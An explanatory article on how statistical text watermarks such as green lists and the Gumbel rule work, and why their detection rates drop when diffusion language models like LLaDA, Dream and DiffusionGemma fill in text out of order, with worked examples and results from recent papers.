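# Watermarking and tracing AI text when diffusion models write it

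## How does a text watermark work, and how does a diffusion model write?

A text watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a language model's output that lets software later identify the text as that model's work. Anyone with the secret key can test the words for a slight but consistent bias that unmarked writing lacks. Researchers developed the best-known schemes in 2022 and 2023 for autoregressive models, which write from left to right, one word or piece of a word at a time. Diffusion language models instead start with a stretch of blanks or random words and fill in or revise many places at once, over several rounds. Most existing watermarks depend on left-to-right order, so diffusion models pose a practical problem for providers who must mark AI text by law and for investigators who want to trace it.

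### Tokens, probabilities and sampling

A language model reads and writes tokens. A token may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, and a typical vocabulary holds from 50,000 to a few hundred thousand of them. At each step, an autoregressive model takes the tokens so far and computes a number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. If the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 67%, 24% and 9%.

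The software then either draws one token at random in those proportions, which is called sampling, or takes the most probable one, which is called greedy decoding. Before the softmax, it divides the logits by a setting called temperature, and lowering this setting brings sampling closer to greedy decoding. At temperature 0.5, the leading token's probability in this example rises from 67% to 87%, and at zero the software always picks it.

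Watermarking software works by steering that random draw. It can do this without anyone noticing when many tokens would do equally well (high entropy), but it has little room to steer when one token is almost certain.

*Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues, 2025) divides the usual text watermark into three parts. A context hash combines the tokens just before the current position with a secret key to produce a number that looks random. A changed sampling step uses this number to decide which tokens to prefer at that position. The detector recomputes the hash at every position in the finished text and tests whether the preferred tokens appear more often than chance would explain. The detector does not need the model, because the text still contains the tokens that went into each hash.

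The designer chooses how many preceding tokens go into the hash, a number that *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) calls h. With h = 1, the same preferences follow a given token every time it appears. A larger h makes the preferences more varied, but editing one word disrupts the hash for more of the tokens after it.

### The green list

The standard example is from *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023). At each position, a hash of the previous token seeds a random number generator, which splits the vocabulary into a green list, containing a fraction γ (gamma) of all tokens, and a red list. The software adds a constant δ (delta) to the logit of every green token, then applies the softmax and samples as usual.

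With δ = 2, each green token's weight is multiplied by e², or about 7.4. If the green tokens together had 30% of the probability before, they now have 76%. If they had only 0.1%, because a single red token was nearly certain, they now have 0.7%, and the model still picks that red token almost every time. The same paper also describes a harsher rule that bans red tokens outright. In many texts, "Obama" almost always follows "Barack", so if the hash happened to make "Obama" red, this rule would forbid the only sensible continuation.

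Text written without the key lands on green tokens at the rate γ, by luck. For a text of T tokens, G of them green, the detector computes

z = (G − γT) / √(T × γ × (1 − γ))

which is the surplus of green tokens measured in standard deviations. Take a passage of 200 tokens with γ = 0.25. Luck predicts 50 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 6.1. If the detector counts 80, then z = (80 − 50) / 6.1, about 4.9. Unmarked text would score that high roughly once in two million passages.

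The detector flags a text when its score passes a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more watermarked text but also flags more human writing. Kirchenbauer and colleagues set it at z = 4, which in theory gives 3 false positives in 100,000. They tested this on 200-token passages from OPT-1.3B, a small open model, with γ = 0.5 and δ = 2. The passages contained 159.5 green tokens on average, compared with the 100 expected by chance, and the detector flagged 98.4% of them. Nearly all the misses were low-entropy texts, typically ones the model had memorized from its training data. The detector missed none of the three quarters of passages with the highest entropy.

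The theoretical false-positive rate assumes that each token is an independent trial, but repeated phrases violate this assumption. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a human-written article that uses the full name thirty times will contain thirty green tokens because of one chance assignment. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend that the detector count each distinct pair of tokens only once.

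Research papers often compare watermarks by their TPR at 1% FPR (true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate). The experimenter sets the threshold so that the detector flags 1% of unmarked texts, then measures the share of marked texts it flags. In the 200-token example, this threshold is 65 green tokens, whereas z = 4 requires 75. A university that checked 10,000 honest essays at the 1% setting would wrongly flag about 100 of them, but would expect to flag fewer than one at z = 4. So a detector that catches 99% of marked texts at the 1% setting may catch noticeably fewer at a threshold strict enough to use for accusations.

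### The Gumbel rule

A green list changes the probabilities that the model computed, but another approach leaves them unchanged. In *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* (2022), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described a prototype of this approach from a year on leave at OpenAI. The server already needs random numbers to sample, so Aaronson proposed replacing them with numbers that only look random and that the key-holder can recompute.

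In what Aaronson, in *Theory and AI Alignment*, calls the "Gumbel Softmax Scheme", the key, the recent context and each candidate token together yield a number r between 0 and 1. The software picks the token with the largest

r^(1/p)

where p is the model's probability for that token. Say there are two candidates, with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and the keyed numbers come out at 0.5 and 0.9. The results are 0.37 and 0.70, so the less likely token wins this time. Averaged over all possible keys, it wins exactly 30% of the time.

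The token with the largest r^(1/p) is also the one with the smallest −ln(r)/p. When r is uniform between 0 and 1, −ln(r)/p is distributed like the waiting time for a random event that happens at rate p. Among several independent events of this kind, each comes first with a probability proportional to its rate. The rates here are the model's probabilities, which sum to one, so each token is chosen with exactly the probability the model gave it. Distortion-free means that the output distribution, averaged over keys, does not change. With a single fixed key, though, the same context always produces the same values of r.

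*Watermarking in vLLM* (Rialland, Veitner and Ruiz, 2026) explains how vLLM, an open-source engine for serving language models, implements the scheme. vLLM adds keyed noise from the Gumbel distribution to each token's log-probability and picks the token with the largest sum, which is always the same token that the formula above selects. By default, the hash covers the last four tokens.

For detection, the software recomputes r for each token that actually appears and takes the mean of

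−ln(1 − r)

over the text. On unmarked text r is uniform and the mean is close to 1; equivalently, as *Theory Proofs for Aaronson's LLM Water Mark Method* (2024) puts it, the expected total over T tokens is T. Marked text scores higher, because winning tokens tend to have an r near 1. How much higher depends on how much choice the model had. With ten equally likely candidates the expected score per token is 2.93. With two it is 1.5, and with only one possible token it is 1, the same as for unmarked text. Over 200 tokens, a threshold of about 1.17 gives a false-positive rate of 1%.

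There is one condition: the model has to sample. At temperature zero there are no random numbers to replace.

### Measuring the cost to quality

Detection figures are of little use unless the watermarked text is still good, and the usual quick check of quality is perplexity. A second language model, the reference model, assigns a probability to each token of the text given the tokens before it. Perplexity is e raised to the average of −ln of those probabilities. A value of 10 means that the reference model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity usually means better text, but repetitive text also has low perplexity because it is predictable. A watermark that made a model repetitive could therefore look harmless or even helpful by this measure.

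Scores on tasks with checkable answers are a more reliable measure of quality. Rialland and colleagues ran the model Qwen3.5-27B with and without a Gumbel watermark on school mathematics problems, short programming tasks and a test of following instructions. The two sets of scores differed by at most two percentage points, with overlapping error bars, as expected from a scheme that does not alter the distribution. A green list with a large δ does alter it, so a claim that it preserves quality needs more evidence.

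### How a masked diffusion model writes

Diffusion models first became well known as image generators. Training adds noise to a clean image step by step and teaches a network to remove it. Generation starts from pure noise and removes it step by step until an image remains. Words have no natural intermediate state between clean and noisy, so the most common method for text, masked diffusion, uses blanks as its noise.

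*Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents LLaDA, the usual reference point for diffusion language models. LLaDA has 8 billion parameters and was trained from scratch on 2.3 trillion tokens. For each training text, the researchers drew a random fraction t between 0 and 1, replaced each token by a mask symbol with probability t, and trained the network to predict the masked tokens. Some texts therefore lost only a token or two, and others lost nearly all of them. The network can use the text on both sides of a gap, whereas an autoregressive model can use only the text to its left.

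To generate, LLaDA starts with the prompt and a fully masked answer of a chosen length. On every pass it predicts a token for each masked position, keeps some of the predictions and masks the others again. Here is an invented six-word answer in three passes, where a square marks a masked position:

| Pass | Prediction for the whole sentence | What remains after re-masking |
|---|---|---|
| Start | none | □ □ □ □ □ □ |
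| 1 | The boat left before the rain | The □ □ □ the □ |
| 2 | The ferry left before the rain | The □ left before the □ |
| 3 | The ferry left before the storm | The ferry left before the storm |

On the first pass, the model has only the prompt to work from. It gives high probability to "The" and "the", which fit almost any sentence, and much less to "boat" or "rain". It keeps the two most probable words and re-masks the rest. On the second pass, it predicts the other four words again, keeps "left" and "before", and predicts a different word for the vessel. On the last pass, it keeps everything. Under the general rule given by Nie and colleagues, when a pass reduces the masked fraction from t to s, the software re-masks a share s/t of the new predictions. In the example, that is four out of six, then two out of four, then none.

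The model chose the second "the" before filling the position to its left, so there was no preceding word to hash.

The model also predicts each word in a pass independently of the others. In the last pass, it chose "ferry" without taking into account its choice of "storm" at the other end. *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (DiffusionGemma Team, 2026) notes that this can produce local inconsistencies or clashing grammar. With fewer passes, the model writes faster but chooses more words independently of each other.

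LLaDA's published procedures are greedy, taking the most probable token at each masked position. If the software also uses confidence to decide which tokens to keep, as in the example, nothing in the process is random, and the operator would have to turn on token sampling before using a Gumbel watermark.

The unmasking order can follow several rules:

- In random order, the software re-masks positions by chance, which is what the underlying theory prescribes.
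- In confidence-based order, it keeps the predictions with the highest probability, or in some versions those with the lowest entropy, and re-masks the others.
- In block-by-block order, it cuts the answer into blocks and finishes them from left to right, with either of the other rules inside each block.

Confidence-based order is popular because it works well. *MDPO* (2025), a paper on training and sampling for these models, reports that this order significantly outperforms random order on downstream tasks. It also notes that both of LLaDA's rules consider only newly predicted tokens for re-masking, so a token that has been kept is never re-masked later. The paper proposes tracking the highest confidence each position has reached so far and using that record to decide which tokens to re-mask.

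Generating text block by block is a compromise between diffusion and autoregression. The model can fill in the words within a block in any order, but it finalizes each block before starting the next.

### Other kinds of diffusion

Masks are one choice of noise among several. The three kinds in the current literature differ in what the model starts from:

- Masked diffusion starts from mask symbols and replaces them with tokens.
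- Uniform-state diffusion starts from random tokens and swaps them for better ones.
- Continuous diffusion represents tokens as lists of numbers, adds and removes noise there as an image model does, and converts the result to words.

Most recent models use masks, according to *Audio-Native Speech Recognition with a Frozen Discrete-Diffusion Language Model* (2026). The main exception is DiffusionGemma, which Google DeepMind released in June 2026. It starts with a "canvas" of 256 random tokens. On each pass, it keeps the predictions with low entropy and replaces the rest with new random tokens. It can make up to 48 passes but needs about 12 on average, so it produces about 20 tokens per pass. For a longer answer, it appends the finished canvas to the prompt and starts a new one, according to *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026).

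Keeping a token is less permanent in DiffusionGemma than in LLaDA. *One Block Ahead* (2026), which builds on DiffusionGemma, explains that acceptance lasts for a single pass and that no position is final until the whole block is. A watermark that reads neighbouring words before then may therefore be reading words that will not appear in the final text.

Continuous diffusion for text drew a lot of attention briefly in 2022, then nearly disappeared. *Continuous diffusion language models* (Dieleman, 2026) suggests two likely causes: the rush to match autoregressive models at scale after ChatGPT, and a 2023 estimate that one such diffusion model was 64 times less efficient to train. Researchers began to return to the approach in 2026. One attraction for watermarking is that its starting noise resembles the noise that carries the signal in some image watermarks.

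### Which diffusion language models are in use

The clearest commercial example at the end of 2026 is Inception's Mercury. *Introducing Mercury 2.5* reports that thousands of developers and dozens of enterprises run Mercury 2 in production, for search, voice and coding products. Mercury 3, released on 19 October 2026, writes 1,068 tokens per second. Inception's *Diffusion at Scale* names early customers in customer support, tutoring and web browsing by AI agents. Customers use the model through an online interface, so whoever runs the servers controls the sampling step and any watermark in it.

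Google DeepMind's Gemini Diffusion, from 2025, is also proprietary. DiffusionGemma is an open model that draws on the same research, and developers have already adapted it for speech recognition and for drafting radiology reports. Google still labels it experimental. In their announcement, *DiffusionGemma*, O'Donoghue and Flennerhag (2026) recommend the ordinary, autoregressive Gemma 4 where quality matters most. DiffusionGemma can also write autoregressively with only a small loss in performance, so knowing which model produced a text is not enough to tell how it was written.

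Researchers do much of their testing on two open models from 2025, LLaDA and Dream. A later version of LLaDA, LLaDA 2.1 Flash, has 100 billion parameters. The DiffusionGemma Team also lists Seed Diffusion and Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion among recent diffusion models.

Most deployed AI text is still autoregressive. The DiffusionGemma Team write that autoregressive models "dominate" the field, and Dieleman wrote in August 2026 that language models are autoregressive "by and large". Part of the reason is economic. Diffusion is fastest when a chip serves one user or a few, but a busy cloud service can already keep its chips occupied by handling many requests together. O'Donoghue and Flennerhag concede that diffusion offers diminishing returns in that setting and may cost more to run.

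## What goes wrong when an existing watermark is run on a diffusion model?

A green-list watermark hashes the preceding word to decide which words to favour next. A masked diffusion model often chooses a word while the position to its left is still masked, so the software has nothing to hash and cannot determine which words to favour. The detector is run on the finished text, where every word has a left neighbour, so it scores these positions even though no words were favoured there.

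### A worked example

In the earlier example, the model wrote "The ferry left before the storm" in three passes. Suppose the watermark hashes one preceding token.

| Word | Pass | Left neighbour | Neighbour's pass | Marked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ferry | 3 | The | 1 | yes |
| left | 2 | ferry | 3 | no |
| before | 2 | left | 2 | no |
| the | 1 | before | 2 | no |
| storm | 3 | the | 1 | yes |

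Two of the five scored positions are watermarked. The detector skips the opening "The" because the preceding token is in the prompt. "Before" is not watermarked because the model chose it in the same pass as "left", when both positions were still masked. If the watermark hashed two preceding tokens, the detector would score four positions and only "storm" would be watermarked.

The detector checks "left" against the green list for "ferry", but the software did not use that list when it chose "left". The word is therefore green only by chance, with probability γ. Hashing the mask symbol when choosing "left" would not help, because the detector would hash "ferry" and get a different list.

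If the model fills one position at a time in random order, a token's left neighbour is already in place half the time. A watermark that hashes the h preceding tokens needs all h to be filled before the token itself, which happens with probability 1/(h + 1). With the four-token hash that vLLM uses by default, this happens at one position in five on average.

Unmarked positions lower the detector's z-score. If a fraction f of the positions carries the mark, the expected surplus of green tokens falls to f times its full value, and so does z. Because z grows with the square root of the text's length, the detector needs about 1/f² times as much text to make up the loss, or four times as much when f is one half. The 200-token passages that Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested had an average z of about 8.4. At half coverage, the average would be about 4.2, barely above their threshold of 4.

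### How much detection suffers

Gloaguen and colleagues measured the loss in September 2025. Their naive baseline applies the green list wherever the context is complete and samples normally everywhere else. They used 600 prompts from WaterBench, a benchmark for text watermarks, split equally among general questions, financial questions and open-ended instructions. LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B wrote answers of 150 to 300 tokens at temperature 0.5. Both generated tokens in random order, but LLaDA did so within blocks of 25 tokens, which it completed from left to right.

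With a one-token context, γ = 0.25 and δ = 4, the baseline detected 63% of watermarked texts from LLaDA and 49% from Dream at a 1% false positive rate. The scheme that Gloaguen and colleagues designed for diffusion models, which averages the green-list bias over the words that might fill the gap, detected 99% for both. LLaDA's answers averaged 275 tokens and Dream's 213, so length may explain some of the difference between the two models.

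On LLaDA, the baseline still reduced quality about as much as the tailored scheme did, raising perplexity from about 4.8 to 6.9, compared with 6.7 for the tailored scheme. But on Dream, the baseline lowered the average score on six benchmarks from 50.4% to 35.8%, while the tailored scheme lowered it only to 50.1%.

Gloaguen and colleagues also tried a context of two preceding tokens, and the baseline did better, with 0.83 on LLaDA and 0.70 on Dream. This is surprising because two preceding tokens are less often in place than one. But these runs used a nominal δ of 5 instead of 4, so they do not isolate the effect of context length.

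The gap is largest on short texts. At comparable quality, the baseline needed about 350 tokens on LLaDA to match what the tailored scheme reached at about 50. Half coverage would explain only a fourfold difference. The rest of the sevenfold gap probably arises because the tailored scheme also favours tokens that make their neighbours more likely to be green.

In *DMark*, Wu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) ran a similar adaptation in a more realistic order, keeping the most confident predictions first. They used γ = 0.5, δ = 2 and texts of about 200 tokens, which either continued web pages from the C4 collection or answered questions from ELI5, a set of requests for simple explanations.

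| Model | Texts | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 0.5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | C4 | 49.6% | 29.6% |
| LLaDA-8B | ELI5 | 65.0% | 54.4% |
| LLaDA-1.5-8B | C4 | 71.2% | 30.4% |
| LLaDA-1.5-8B | ELI5 | 63.6% | 45.8% |
| Dream-7B | C4 | 54.4% | 32.8% |
| Dream-7B | ELI5 | 59.5% | 41.7% |

The best detection rate, 71.2%, falls to 30.4% when the permitted false-positive rate is halved from 1% to 0.5%. Many marked texts must therefore score only just above the 1% threshold, and an investigator who needed a false-positive rate of 0.5% or lower would miss most marked texts.

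### Why the unmasking order matters

If the model unmasks from left to right, the tokens before each position are already known when it is filled, so the naive baseline becomes the ordinary green-list watermark. Gloaguen and colleagues tested this order on LLaDA and found only a minimal difference between the baseline and their own scheme.

A comparison across two studies also suggests that writing order affects detection. For their green-list baseline on LLaDA 1.5, Hong and No (2026), in *dgMARK*, made the model write from left to right because the naive version was unreliable. With greedy decoding and δ = 2 on C4, they detected 97.3% of texts at 1% FPR. Wu and colleagues got 71.2% with the same model, text collection, δ and greedy decoding, but in confidence-based order. The studies differ in other details, so the order may not explain all of the 26-point gap.

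An operator could make an old watermark work by forcing the model to write from left to right, one token at a time. Each token would have to be final before the next is drawn, because the watermark uses a hash of the preceding token. The model would then lose the speed that is the main reason to use diffusion.

Block-by-block generation falls between the two orders, though at common block sizes it is much closer to random order. The first token in a block always has its left neighbour, because the previous block is finished. The others have theirs half the time if the order inside the block is random. For a block of B tokens the covered share is

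(B + 1) / (2B)

which is 56% for blocks of 8 and 52% for blocks of 25. Writing several tokens per pass lowers it further, since neighbours chosen together cannot use each other. With blocks of 32 and eight random positions per pass, about 41% of tokens would have their left neighbour, compared with 52% at one position per pass.

Generating tokens in order of confidence works somewhat better than random order. Wu and colleagues found that, with blocks of 32, 67% of LLaDA's tokens on ELI5 had their left neighbour in place when they were generated. In *TANGO*, Arabi, Weinberger and colleagues (2026) paired each token with the one two places to its left and found that about 60% of pairs on LLaDA could carry the mark when the software checked only leftwards. One likely reason is that a word is easier to predict when the text just before it is known, so confident predictions tend to spread rightwards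 from finished text.

Many tests still generate tokens in random order. *DenMark* (2026), for example, evaluates watermarks on the LLaDA family with random order inside blocks of 25 tokens, and on Dream with random order throughout. Gloaguen and colleagues expect deployed models to favour low-entropy positions because this produces better text. On LLaDA, it cut the perplexity of unmarked text by about 40% compared with random order. Tests in random order probably understate how often context is available in practice. They also overstate how much choice the model has when it picks a token.

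### Positions with little choice left

Even when the software can compute the hash, a watermark can barely influence which token is chosen at positions where one token is almost certain. A model that decodes in order of confidence fills those positions first.

The same rule can also discard the picks that carry the most signal. Suppose a Gumbel watermark picks a token with a probability of 30% over one with 70%. That pick helps the detector most, but its low probability makes the software more likely to discard it. By the time the software draws for that position again, the surrounding words may have already determined the token. Arabi and colleagues found that a Gumbel watermark keyed to the preceding token was hard to detect, and they think the likely reason is that the software chooses near-certain positions early.

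One baseline in Gloaguen and colleagues' study helps separate this problem from missing context. The baseline, a scheme by Kuditipudi and colleagues, uses a long key to supply random numbers for each position in the text. It does not hash neighbouring tokens, so it works in any order, yet Gloaguen and colleagues' tailored green list clearly outperformed it. They attribute this to the temperature of 0.5, which leaves too little randomness for the key to control.

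At temperature zero, whether a watermark works depends on whether it changes the logits or the final probabilities. Raban, Fetaya and Chechik (2026) note in *LR-DWM* that the scheme of Gloaguen and colleagues cannot work at this setting. It adjusts the final probabilities, but one token already has all of the probability. Wu and colleagues still obtained a signal from LLaDA at temperature zero because they add δ to the logits of green tokens before the software picks the largest logit. A green token can then overtake a red one that leads by less than δ.

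### Tokens that change after they are chosen

A watermark can also lose its signal when the model revises a token it had already accepted. With a one-token hash, a single replacement affects two positions. The new token may not be on the green list for its position, and the detector checks the token to its right against a different list because that token's left neighbour has changed.

Wu and colleagues give an example of how this happens. Early in generation, a model may predict "the" two places before "network", and the software uses the green list for "the" to choose the word in between, "neural". If the model then writes "deep" instead of "the", the detector will check "neural" against the green list for "deep". In their example "the" is only a prediction, but the same mismatch occurs if the model writes "the" and later replaces it.

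How often this happens depends on the model. Wu and colleagues write that a diffusion model can overwrite any token over several steps, but Arabi and colleagues say the standard decoders for LLaDA and Dream never revise a token they have kept. Revision matters for DiffusionGemma and newer models such as LLaDA 2.1, which can edit tokens already written.

In *TIDEmark*, Luxembourg, Tsur and Permuter (2026) point out that many different sequences of predictions and revisions can produce the same text, so the detector cannot reconstruct which one did. They propose watermarking a block only once it is complete. The software saves the probabilities it used when it last wrote each token, then redraws the whole block from them with the watermark applied.

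Waiting for LLaDA 2.1 to finish a block before marking its tokens made the watermark easier to detect than marking each token as the model wrote it. The comparison used green-list and Gumbel watermarks keyed to position, so missing context played no part. At a 1% false positive rate, the green list's true positive rate rose from 51.1% to 82.4% for code completion, and the Gumbel watermark's rose from 13.5% to 26.5% for news summaries.

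These gains fit the idea that revisions erase part of the mark, but revision cannot fully explain them. On the original LLaDA, which does not revise its tokens, waiting also improved the green list's result on news summaries from 39.5% to 47.0%, though it lowered the Gumbel watermark's from 63.5% to 20.5%.

Waiting also lowers quality, because the model has no later passes to adjust the other words to fit the redrawn ones. When LLaDA 2.1 wrote news summaries with the green list, perplexity was about 5.6 if the software marked tokens as it went and 24.5 if it waited. Unmarked text had a perplexity of 4.1.

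Revision that the software controls can strengthen a watermark. *DenMark* describes a scheme called UMR that masks low-confidence tokens again to strengthen those with weak watermark evidence.

### Which schemes still run

Any watermark that hashes preceding tokens stops working in its original form, because it needs tokens that may not have been generated yet. A green list with a one-token hash still works if it skips the positions without context, but its detection rate falls to the roughly 50% to 70% given above. Gloaguen and colleagues adapted the Gumbel watermark in the same way. At 1% FPR, its detection rate was about 30 points below that of their own scheme at a low strength of δ = 2.

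Longer hashes do worse in principle. When tokens are generated in random order, a four-token hash covers only a fifth of the positions, so it would need about 25 times as much text to reach the same detection score as full coverage would.

The schemes that run unchanged do not depend on neighbouring tokens. The fixed green list, known as Unigram, favours the same words everywhere. PatternMark, in the version that Gloaguen and colleagues tested, favours one half of the vocabulary at even positions and the other half at odd ones. GaussMark puts its signal in the model's weights, so the operator applies it the same way whatever order the model writes in. Watermarks keyed to position also run in any order, but some are rarely detected. In tests by Luxembourg and colleagues, a position-keyed Gumbel watermark applied during generation was detected in only 2.1% of LLaDA 2.1's code completions at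 a 1% false positive rate.

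## Can the green list be repaired by averaging over words not yet chosen?

Averaging largely repairs the green list. A masked diffusion model makes predictions even for blanks it is not about to fill, so when a word's left neighbour is missing, the software can average the green-list bonus over the words likely to go there. Gloaguen and colleagues built their watermark on this idea, and it reached the 99% detection rate given above. Later schemes fill the gap with less computation or better predictions. Work on one of them also showed that the averaging scheme makes the model repeat itself when LLaDA generates text in its default order.

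### An example with two candidates

Suppose the left neighbour is masked, and the model gives it a 70% chance of being token a and a 30% chance of being token b. At the current position, tokens x and y are equally likely. The key makes x green after a and y green after b, and δ is 4.

If the neighbour were known to be a, the software would add 4 to the logit of x. Since it is not known, the software adds 4 × 0.7 = 2.8 to x and 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 to y. The probability of x rises from 0.50 to

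e^2.8 / (e^2.8 + e^1.2)

which is about 0.83. The chance that the chosen token turns out green is then 0.83 × 0.7 + 0.17 × 0.3, or about 0.63, up from 0.50.

With a known neighbour the chance would have been 0.98, so averaging alone recovers only part of the loss. But the software can act again when it fills the neighbour. Suppose it chose x, and the model still gives token a 70% and token b 30%. Token a would make x green, so the software adds 4 to the logit of a, which raises its probability to 99%. If the software had chosen y, the same step would raise b from 30% to 96%. Across both cases, the position ends up green about 99% of the time. Real text is more complicated, because choosing x usually changes the model's predictions for the neighbour, and the neighbour has a left neighbour of its own.

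### The general rule

Gloaguen and colleagues derive both adjustments from a single optimisation problem. On each pass, the model produces a probability distribution p for every position t. The watermark replaces p with a distribution q that maximises the expected share of green tokens without moving too far from p.

Let G(s, v) be 1 if token v is green when the context hash is s, and 0 otherwise. Let h(s) be the probability that the context at position t will have hash s once the text is finished. The expected number of green tokens, which Gloaguen and colleagues call the energy J, is

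J(q) = Σ over t, s and v of h(s) × G(s, v) × q(v)

Dividing J by the text's length gives the expected green share. Multiplying h by q is valid because the model draws each position independently within a pass and no token belongs to its own context.

The limit on distortion uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution has moved from another:

KL(q, p) = Σ over v of q(v) × ln(q(v) / p(v))

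It is zero when q equals p, and the problem requires it to stay at or below a constant ε at every position. The best q then has the form

q(v) ∝ p(v) × exp(δ × α(v))

where α(v) is the derivative of J with respect to q(v), or how many more green tokens to expect per unit of probability moved to v. For each position there is one value of δ that brings the divergence exactly to ε. In the logits, this amounts to adding δ × α(v), much like an ordinary green list except that the bonus varies from token to token.

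The formula is circular because α depends on the distributions at other positions, which the watermark also changes. The software starts from the model's own probabilities and could repeat the calculation until the results stop changing. In tests, one round gave nearly all the benefit.

When the context is just the left neighbour, α(v) is the sum of two quantities:

- The expectation boost is the probability that v will be green, averaged over the tokens that might stand to its left.
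- The predictive bias is the probability that the token to its right will be green if v stands before it.

In the example above, the expectation boost favoured x while its neighbour was masked, and the predictive bias favoured a once x was in place. Using both detected more texts at a given perplexity than using either alone. If the model has to write from left to right without access to later tokens, only the expectation boost remains, and the rule becomes exactly the green list of Kirchenbauer and colleagues.

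### Hashing words that do not exist yet

With a one-token context, each hash is as probable as the neighbouring token that produces it. Longer contexts are harder, because checking every possible sequence would take far too long. Gloaguen and colleagues avoid this by using simple hashes. One of them, SumHash, adds up the context tokens' ID numbers in the vocabulary.

Suppose one context position holds token 3 with probability 0.6 or token 5 with probability 0.4, and another holds token 10 or token 12 with equal probability. The sum is 13 with probability 0.3, 15 with probability 0.5 and 17 with probability 0.2. The distribution of the sum is a convolution, which a fast Fourier transform computes quickly even for a large vocabulary. To save more time, the software considers only the 50 most probable tokens or hashes at each position. The context can include the token to the right as well as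 those to the left.

The detector stays the same because every token is known by the time it runs. It does not need the discarded predictions or the order in which the tokens were written. It counts each distinct pair of context and token once and applies a binomial test, the exact form of the z-test described earlier. Gloaguen and colleagues checked the false-positive rate with 100 different keys on 10,000 unmarked news texts of 200 tokens. At a nominal rate of 1%, the detector flagged 1.7% of texts under the worst key with a one-token context, and 1.1% with a two-token context.

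### Detection and quality

In the main tests, the detection rate was 99% with each of the three contexts, but quality fell by varying amounts. GPT-4o rated the answers from 1 to 10, and the accuracy column averages six benchmarks.

| Model | Context | δ | Perplexity | Judge | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | no watermark | – | 4.8 | 8.95 | 59.4% |
| LLaDA-8B | left neighbour | 4 | 6.7 | 8.43 | 56.0% |
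| LLaDA-8B | both neighbours | 5 | 6.0 | 8.60 | 53.7% |
| LLaDA-8B | two tokens to the left | 5 | 6.0 | 8.59 | 54.5% |
| Dream-7B | no watermark | – | 7.0 | 8.45 | 50.4% |
| Dream-7B | left neighbour | 4 | 10.2 | 7.76 | 50.1% |
| Dream-7B | both neighbours | 5 | 8.8 | 7.85 | 47.0% |
| Dream-7B | two tokens to the left | 5 | 8.6 | 7.90 | 47.6% |

Scores on some tests fell much more than the average. With the left neighbour as context, LLaDA's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 65.0% to 55.1%. With both neighbours, its score on short Python problems fell from 23.8% to 15.8%. Dream's score on school mathematics barely changed with the left neighbour as context, but fell from 38.1% to about 24% with either of the longer contexts. LLaDA's average score was higher, at 58.5%, under the naive baseline with two preceding tokens, but that baseline detected fewer marked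 texts.

Gloaguen and colleagues ran these benchmarks at temperature 0.1, as both models' developers recommend. At such a low temperature the output varies little, so a watermark has to distort it more to be detectable. The scheme may therefore reduce accuracy less at temperature 0.5, which the detection tests used.

Writing several tokens per pass makes the watermark stronger, although it weakens the naive baseline. The optimisation assumes that the software draws the whole text at once from q, and fewer passes bring generation closer to that assumption.

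The scheme also works when the model fills a gap in existing text. Gloaguen and colleagues removed 200 tokens from the middle of news articles and had DreamOn, a version of Dream designed for this task, fill the gaps at temperature 0.8. The detector flagged 99% of the filled-in passages, and perplexity hardly changed.

### Why the KL limit did worse

Gloaguen and colleagues got much better detection at the same perplexity when they dropped the KL limit, which was meant to protect quality, and used one constant δ everywhere. To explain this, they consider two tokens that fit equally well and each have a probability of 50%, but only one is green. The ideal watermark would always pick the green one, which wouldn't make the text worse. But doing so produces a large KL divergence, so the limit prevents it.

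The limit also misallocates distortion when the model is nearly certain. The optimal solution uses the whole allowance at every position, so the software raises δ until it reaches the limit. Take ε = 0.6, which lets a tied green token rise from 50% to 98%, about the same as a constant δ of 4. Now suppose the only green candidate has a probability of 0.01%. A constant δ of 4 would raise it to about 0.5%, but under the KL limit the model could choose it about 10% of the time. A limit tight enough to prevent this would leave little room to favor green tokens in ties.

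### Guessing one word, or looking to the right

A simpler repair is to guess the missing word. In DMark, Wu and colleagues take the most probable token for the masked left neighbour and use its green list as if that token were already there. This can fail badly when the guess is wrong, whereas averaging spreads the bonus over the alternatives.

Wu and colleagues also use the next token to the right. If it is already in place, the software can work out which tokens at the current position would make it green, and favours them. They call this set of tokens the backward green list.

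This greatly increases coverage, because the software can mark a pair of neighbours whichever of the two it chooses first. In "The ferry left before the storm", the naive baseline marked only "ferry" and "storm", two of the five scored positions. With backward lists, choosing "ferry" on the last pass can also make "left" green, and choosing "before" can make the following "the" green, which brings the total to four. Only "before" remains unmarked, because the model chose it in the same pass as "left". If the model writes one token per pass, the software can mark every pair.

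DMark's strongest version combines the two methods. It uses both neighbours and guesses whichever is missing. These are the detection rates at a 1% false-positive rate, with γ = 0.5, δ = 2 and about 200 tokens:

| Model | Texts | Guessed left neighbour | Two-sided, no guessing | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | C4 | 54.2% | 74.2% | 92.0% |
| LLaDA-8B | ELI5 | 76.0% | 88.0% | 99.2% |
| LLaDA-1.5-8B | C4 | 76.8% | 87.6% | 96.8% |
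| LLaDA-1.5-8B | ELI5 | 77.6% | 86.2% | 99.0% |
| Dream-7B | C4 | 70.3% | 82.0% | 97.2% |
| Dream-7B | ELI5 | 79.3% | 85.6% | 99.5% |

Guessing alone improves on the naive baseline by 5 to 20 points, and two-sided lists by 16 to 28. Some of the gain from two-sided lists may come from a larger bonus rather than better coverage. A token on both lists receives the bonus twice, so δ = 2 can raise its logit by as much as 4, compared with 2 under the baseline. At a stricter false-positive rate of 0.5%, the combined version detected 80% of LLaDA's C4 texts, and the baseline detected 30%.

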